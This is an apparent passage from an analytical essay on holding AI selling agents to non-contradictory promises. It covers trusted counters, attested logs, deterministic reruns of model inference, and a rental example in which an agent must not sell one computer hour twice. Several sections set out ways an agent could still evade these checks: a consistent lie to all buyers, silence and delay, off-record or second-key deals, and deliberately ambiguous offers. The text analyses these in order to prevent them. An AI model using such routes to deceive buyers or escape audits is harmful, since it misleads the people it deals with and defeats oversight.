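Binding the model to one public story would be too broad, because thousands of companies may use the same model to sell different things. An agent can also continue after its model is replaced. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved an agent from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude while keeping its identity, memory and task history. If the agent's promises belonged to the model, the operator could escape them by switching models.

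A permanent identifier for the agent isn't enough either. Zhao and Zhao point out that copying an agent's files to two servers gives both copies the same identifier. In their design, only one copy at a time has authority to act, and that authority carries a number that goes up each time the agent moves to a new server. Software that checks this number rejects commands from the old copy. But their guarantee doesn't cover a separate copy that still has working passwords or keys, unless the services it contacts also check the number or revoke its access.

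For the exclusive hour, binding the operator makes most sense, since the operator owns the machine and decides how many agents sell time on it. This also fits the Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation from UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they haven't, an action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and that person can't disown it merely because the outcome was unexpected. The official guide avoids describing AI systems as "autonomous" because the word might suggest that they have a will of their own.

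The operator then has to divide its rights among its agents. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend 100 units and then splits into two copies. If each copy inherits the full limit, together they can spend 200. A digest of the software doesn't reveal the problem, because identical copies have the same digest.

Zhu and Wang's remedy is a trusted ledger outside the agents. When an agent splits, the ledger divides the agent's remaining budget among the copies and gives any exclusive right to at most one of them. If someone restores an older version of an agent, the ledger treats it as a new agent and doesn't return budget already spent. In the computer rental example, only one copy would receive the right to sell the Friday 14:00 slot. Their prototype made the expected decision in all 64 runs of 32 test cases,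 but it doesn't yet authenticate callers or use public-key signatures.

The ledger keeps an honest operator's copies from contradicting one another, while the counter lets buyers who don't trust the operator detect or prevent a conflict. The record of each promise can also include the instance and the model, which helps to trace a fault without giving either a separate set of promises.

### What a buyer has to check

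The guarantee depends on the buyers as well as on the counter. B should accept the promise only if it passes all these checks:

| Check | Basis |
|---|---|
| The record names the machine, the hour and B in the fixed format. | Inference from the variation in models' answers |
| The attestation comes from the counter that the operator's published catalogue assigns to these promises. | A2M and TrInc require readers to know the right log or counter; the catalogue is an inference |
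| The attestation moves the hour's own counter from 0 to 1, or B has read the full shared log up to a new status attestation and found no earlier promise of the hour. | Published results on attestations, applied here to items for sale |
| B ignores any promise that comes without an attestation. | Levin and colleagues' rule for PeerReview, applied here to buyers |

If A and B both follow this rule, they can't both accept the hour. If the hour has its own counter, any valid records A and B hold for it are for the same slot, so by Clement and colleagues' definition of non-equivocation they must be the same record. That record names only one buyer, and each buyer accepts only a record that names them, so only the named buyer can accept. If the promises share a log, they are in different slots, and the buyer with the later slot has read the earlier promise and must have refused.

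The proof assumes that the trusted component works, that both buyers have the same catalogue and that no two entries overlap. It also covers only buyers who follow the rule. If B accepts a promise the agent makes in chat, B may arrive on Friday expecting to use the machine, even though A's attestation is valid.

A marketplace's terms could state that only an attested promise binds the seller, so that A and B know which messages to ignore. The European Law Institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* suggests that companies set the conditions for automated contracting in such terms or in a framework contract. The clause may not hold against consumers, because UNCITRAL's guide leaves consumer protection law in force, and a court might still enforce what the seller's agent promised in chat.

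## What could a bound agent still get away with?

If the rental company's agent has to use a trusted counter and buyers accept only attested promises, the agent can't sell the same hour to two of them. But according to Chun and colleagues, a faulty machine with a trusted log can still "stop or lie consistently". An agent that deals with people can also make promises outside the log, or choose words that two buyers will understand differently.

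### The same lie to everyone

The agent could publish an offer that lists machine 3 with 80 gigabytes of graphics memory when it has 40. Every buyer would get the same valid attestation. The trusted component stores the offer but cannot inspect the machine.

A trusted log alone does not stop a replicated service from returning wrong results. In A2M-PBFT-EA, the client also waits for enough matching replies to be sure that at least one comes from a correct replica. This works only because the program is deterministic. Otherwise, correct replicas could give different replies, and the client might never receive enough that match.

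Even matching replies prove only that the result follows from the request. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a leader that proposes deleting the only usable backup. If the command is valid, PBFT and similar protocols will execute it on every replica.

Language models are hard to use as replicas. Classical protocols reach agreement on byte-identical values, and *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) points out that language models don't supply them. The models may also fail to follow the protocol. In *Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026), groups of language-model agents exchanged messages to settle on a number, and none had a reason to prefer a particular one. A single malicious agent was enough to make agreement collapse. Ordinary software could count the votes instead, but copies of one model may still make the same mistake, just as identical replicas can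 share a bug.

### Running the model again

PeerReview's witnesses check a node by replaying its program. For a language model, this is possible only if the operator records much more than the question and the answer.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, separated computations that are truly random from those that only look random because the checker lacks information. Only one source of true randomness turned up. Some software for compressed models lets parallel parts of the chip add to the same number in whatever order they finish. Otherwise, unmodified software gave identical results, bit for bit, when these conditions stayed the same:

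- the type of chip
- the exact model weights
- the way the chips divide the work
- the software versions
- the batch size at each step

The operator must also record the random choices that select each token, which Cankaya's list leaves out. The checker doesn't need the same chips, because an emulator on ordinary processors can reproduce their rounding. In one test on part of a small model, the emulator matched all 71 million intermediate values.

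Checking every answer would be expensive, so Cankaya proposes random samples. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* checks find at least one false record is:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. For a large model and exchanges of average length, Cankaya's figures imply that 3,200 checks a day would keep at least 30 server processors busy. But if only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks has about a 0.3% chance of finding one. Sampling therefore deters an operator who cheats often, but a buyer who depends on one particular answer needs that answer to be rerun.

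An operator could instead use a software mode designed to give the same results whatever the server's workload. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such modes in vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. With Gemma 3 4B, every configuration they tried still produced mismatches, for example when the server split a long prompt into different chunks.

Their own system, Vosti, comes with a computer-checked proof of determinism and passed all 5,488 comparisons. It generated text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's special mode, but more slowly than the default mode of either program. It runs on a single graphics chip, and its guarantee doesn't cover different hardware or software versions. *LLM-42* (2026) generates text in the usual way, checks it under fixed conditions and redoes any part that differs, which avoids much of the work of writing special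 low-level code.

A buyer who reruns the model on another system may still get a different answer. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) notes that two deterministic implementations can produce different outputs. *DiFR* (2025) says that real services often mix several types of chip and custom software, so an exact comparison may not be possible.

Checks that compare meanings tolerate small differences between answers, but hidden settings can cause large ones. In an early test by Alimoğlu, two honest answers to the same question were 0.95 apart, almost as far apart as answers to unrelated questions, because the software had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. A provider can also change a model's weights without renaming the model.

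Even a perfect rerun doesn't show that an answer is true. If the operator instructed the model to advertise 80 gigabytes, the rerun will produce the same false offer. Qin and colleagues point out that a system whose output is always zero would be perfectly deterministic. To do a rerun, the auditor must see the model's instructions, which may reveal where the lie came from but may also contain business secrets. If the figure came from an outside tool, Alimoğlu's protocol reuses the recorded figure, so the rerun can check that the answer fits the record but can't detect an error in the record itself.

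A better remedy for a lie about the machine's memory is to let buyers test the machine before their payment becomes final. Testing takes some time on the machine and works only for claims that buyers can test. The shared log makes each test more useful, because a buyer who finds the lie can expose it to everyone who received the same attested offer, whereas buyers who had each been told a different lie would have to find their own.

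### Silence and delay

A bound agent can still withhold information, because a trusted counter can't make it send messages. Suppose the company decides to take machine 3 out of service on Friday, and the agent records this in slot 45. The agent tells A, who books the last free machine elsewhere, but doesn't tell B. It ignores B's requests for a status attestation and blames a network failure. If A and B can't reach each other, B can't learn about slot 45 from A either.

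B may later prove that slot 45 existed and when the agent filled it, but not that the agent withheld it on purpose. This follows from Civit and colleagues' result that silence is never proof of guilt without a known limit on delays. The company could also make its decision and record nothing, so there would be no slot for B to find.

Haeberlen and colleagues treat a silent node as a suspect. When a node doesn't answer a message, the sender passes the message to that node's witnesses, who forward it and ask for a response. Correct nodes can refuse to deal with the suspect until it responds. This gives an agent that depends on customers a reason to answer, but an honest agent with a broken connection also loses business.

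A contract can specify what happens if a message doesn't arrive, regardless of who caused the silence. For example, B could get a refund if no new status attestation arrives by noon on Thursday. The company then pays for network failures it didn't cause, and may raise its prices to cover the refunds.

Alimoğlu's protocol includes a deadline of this kind. For a set time after publishing a commitment, the recorder must keep the input, the output, their context and the rules for checking them available. Otherwise the protocol marks the claim as unavailable. In 15 trials, it did so every time the recorder withheld one of these items. But it can't distinguish a refusal from a network failure or a fault on the challenger's side. The deadline also starts at publication, so it doesn't apply to commitments the recorder never publishes.

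Figuera describes a similar gap in Sello. If the log is empty, the owner can't tell whether the agent did nothing or acted where no participating service could see it. Chosen services could issue receipts at regular intervals even when the agent doesn't contact them, though Figuera hasn't built this. Missing receipts would suggest that someone is suppressing records. At one a minute, each service would issue 1,440 receipts a day, or about 0.7 megabytes. The operator might block these receipts too, and they wouldn't reveal the agent's dealings with services outside the scheme.

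Requiring scheduled statements could also turn some omissions into lies. If the company had to record a list of planned outages every morning, it could hide machine 3's outage only by publishing a false list or missing the deadline, and buyers could use either as evidence. But someone would have to decide in advance what the list must cover.

### Off the record or under a second key

A buyer who relies on a promise without an attestation has no guarantee, but may still get in the way of a buyer who follows the rule. If the agent promises A the Friday hour by telephone and sells it to B through the counter, A may arrive first and get the machine.

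The company could program machine 3 to admit only the buyer named in the attested record. This would stop the agent from honouring the telephone promise by mistake. It wouldn't stop a dishonest operator who controls the login system, although B would still hold proof of the broken promise.

Private deals are harder to detect if both sides want to hide them. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, one node breaks the rules for sharing storage in its messages to a second node, which is also faulty and doesn't report the violation. A third node sees only correct behaviour, so it can't expose the first. Similarly, a buyer who gets a secret discount from the agent has no reason to report it.

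Figuera suggests comparing an agent's activity log with the receipts from the services it contacted. If the log lists a call with no matching receipt, either the agent is lying or the service is helping to hide something. This could reveal some private dealings, but only if many services issue receipts.

The operator can also open a second business with its own key, counter and catalogue. If both businesses list machine 3, each can sell the same Friday hour without reusing a slot. Replicas avoid this problem by accepting only the A2M key and log they already know for each sender. PeerReview likewise requires every key to belong to a unique node, because a node exposed as faulty could otherwise return under a new name.

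When the sellers are companies, a marketplace could check who owns each one and register each machine's serial number to a single catalogue. This takes staff and paperwork, makes it harder for small sellers to join, and means buyers have to rely on the marketplace to notice a front company.

### One offer, two readings

Suppose the agent publishes an offer for machine 3 on "Friday at 14:00" without a time zone. A reads it in London and B in New York, so they have different hours in mind. Both have the same bytes and the same attestation. The agent still satisfies Clement and colleagues' definition, because there is only one message.

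Replicas avoid this problem because they all run the same program, so the same bytes have the same effect on every correct machine. People can interpret the same text differently, so the agent can publish a vague offer and then confirm each buyer's interpretation in a private chat.

Haeberlen and colleagues describe a related problem, where a user follows a protocol's rules without serving its purpose. In a shared storage system, users declare how much space they will contribute. If the rules allow zero, a user who contributes nothing hasn't committed a fault, so no audit can expose them. The designers have to change the rules, for example by setting a minimum.

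The remedy for the rental offer is to include the time zone and define terms such as "exclusive use". The record can contain a digest of the full definitions, so the company can't change them later. Alimoğlu's commitments fix the checking rules in the same way, but this doesn't prove that the recorder chose the rules before seeing the answer. Buyers can avoid this weakness by reading the definitions before accepting an offer, but few may want to read several pages to rent a computer for an hour.

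Software that compares meanings can't find this kind of ambiguity. *Replicating Belief, Not Bits* (2026) proposes that agents agree on approximately the same knowledge instead of identical data. This would help match differently worded versions of the same promise, but it wouldn't reveal that one text expresses two promises, because the copies are identical and any comparison finds no difference.

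It may work better if B restates the promise in B's own words and the agent must log that restatement as part of the sale. If A and B understood the offer differently, the log would then contain two texts to compare. This adds a message to every sale, and a restatement can be ambiguous too.

### When people should hear different things

Research on trusted counters barely addresses whether it is desirable to tell everyone the same thing, since replicas of one service usually have no reason to mislead one another. People and companies, however, often have good reasons to tell different people different things.

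Confidentiality is the most obvious of these reasons. A hospital may not want its competitors to know when it rents computing power or what for, but a log that every buyer can read would show at least part of this. Negotiation also depends on private information. An agent selling a house for its owner shouldn't tell buyers the lowest price the owner would accept, and it may offer one buyer a lower price for a quick sale. If it has to publish every offer, the next buyer will start negotiating from the lowest one.

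An agent that tells everyone the same thing can also give everyone the same wrong answer about a medicine, and nobody will notice by comparing answers. On disputed questions, millions of people might hear only one view. Some variation is also harmless. *Post-Deterministic Distributed Systems* (2026) argues that an agent can reason differently from others and still be correct and authorised to act. If everything an agent says becomes permanent evidence, it might also give only guarded answers, which would make it less useful.

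These objections are strong against a rule that covers everything an agent says, but weaker against one that covers only exclusive promises, public offers, declared policies and reports of past actions, and leaves advice and private quotes free to vary. The agent can protect the hospital just by not saying who rented the machine, and it can still truthfully tell every other buyer that the hour is taken.

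A public log can also hold private records, as Sello's encrypted receipts show. Figuera suggests a service could encrypt a copy for a regulator too. Outsiders can still see which service signed a receipt and which receipts belong to the same authorisation, and this alone may reveal a business relationship. The house seller's agent could log a digest of the lowest acceptable price combined with a random number. Buyers couldn't work out the price from the digest, but the agent could later prove the price hadn't changed.

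A shared record also makes mistakes easier to correct. If the agent has given everyone the same wrong answer, one expert can find the error, and a correction in a later slot can reach everyone. With private answers, each person has to find the error alone. This argument is weaker for disputed questions, which no expert can settle, and that is a good reason to leave opinions out of the rule.

Even a narrow rule has drawbacks. Suppose a negotiator tells each of two buyers that the other has offered more. Both statements can't be true, so a rule about reports of past events would forbid them. Many people would welcome that, but a seller whose agent can't bluff is at a disadvantage against buyers whose agents can. Someone also has to decide which statements the rule covers. An operator has an incentive to cover very few, while a regulator might cover so many that useful private conversations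 become impossible.

The hardest cases are those where refusing to answer reveals information. Suppose an agent answers calls for a women's shelter, and a violent husband asks whether his wife is there. If the agent normally answers such questions and refuses only when the person is present, he can infer from a refusal that she is there. A human receptionist might equivocate, telling him that she isn't there and telling her sister that she is.

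Someone who puts safety first can reasonably defend that lie, and a rule that forbids it could get a person killed. The agent could instead follow a declared policy of never confirming or denying who is staying at the shelter, whoever asks. This protects the wife without giving contradictory answers, but her sister gets no answer either, unless the wife has allowed the shelter to tell her.
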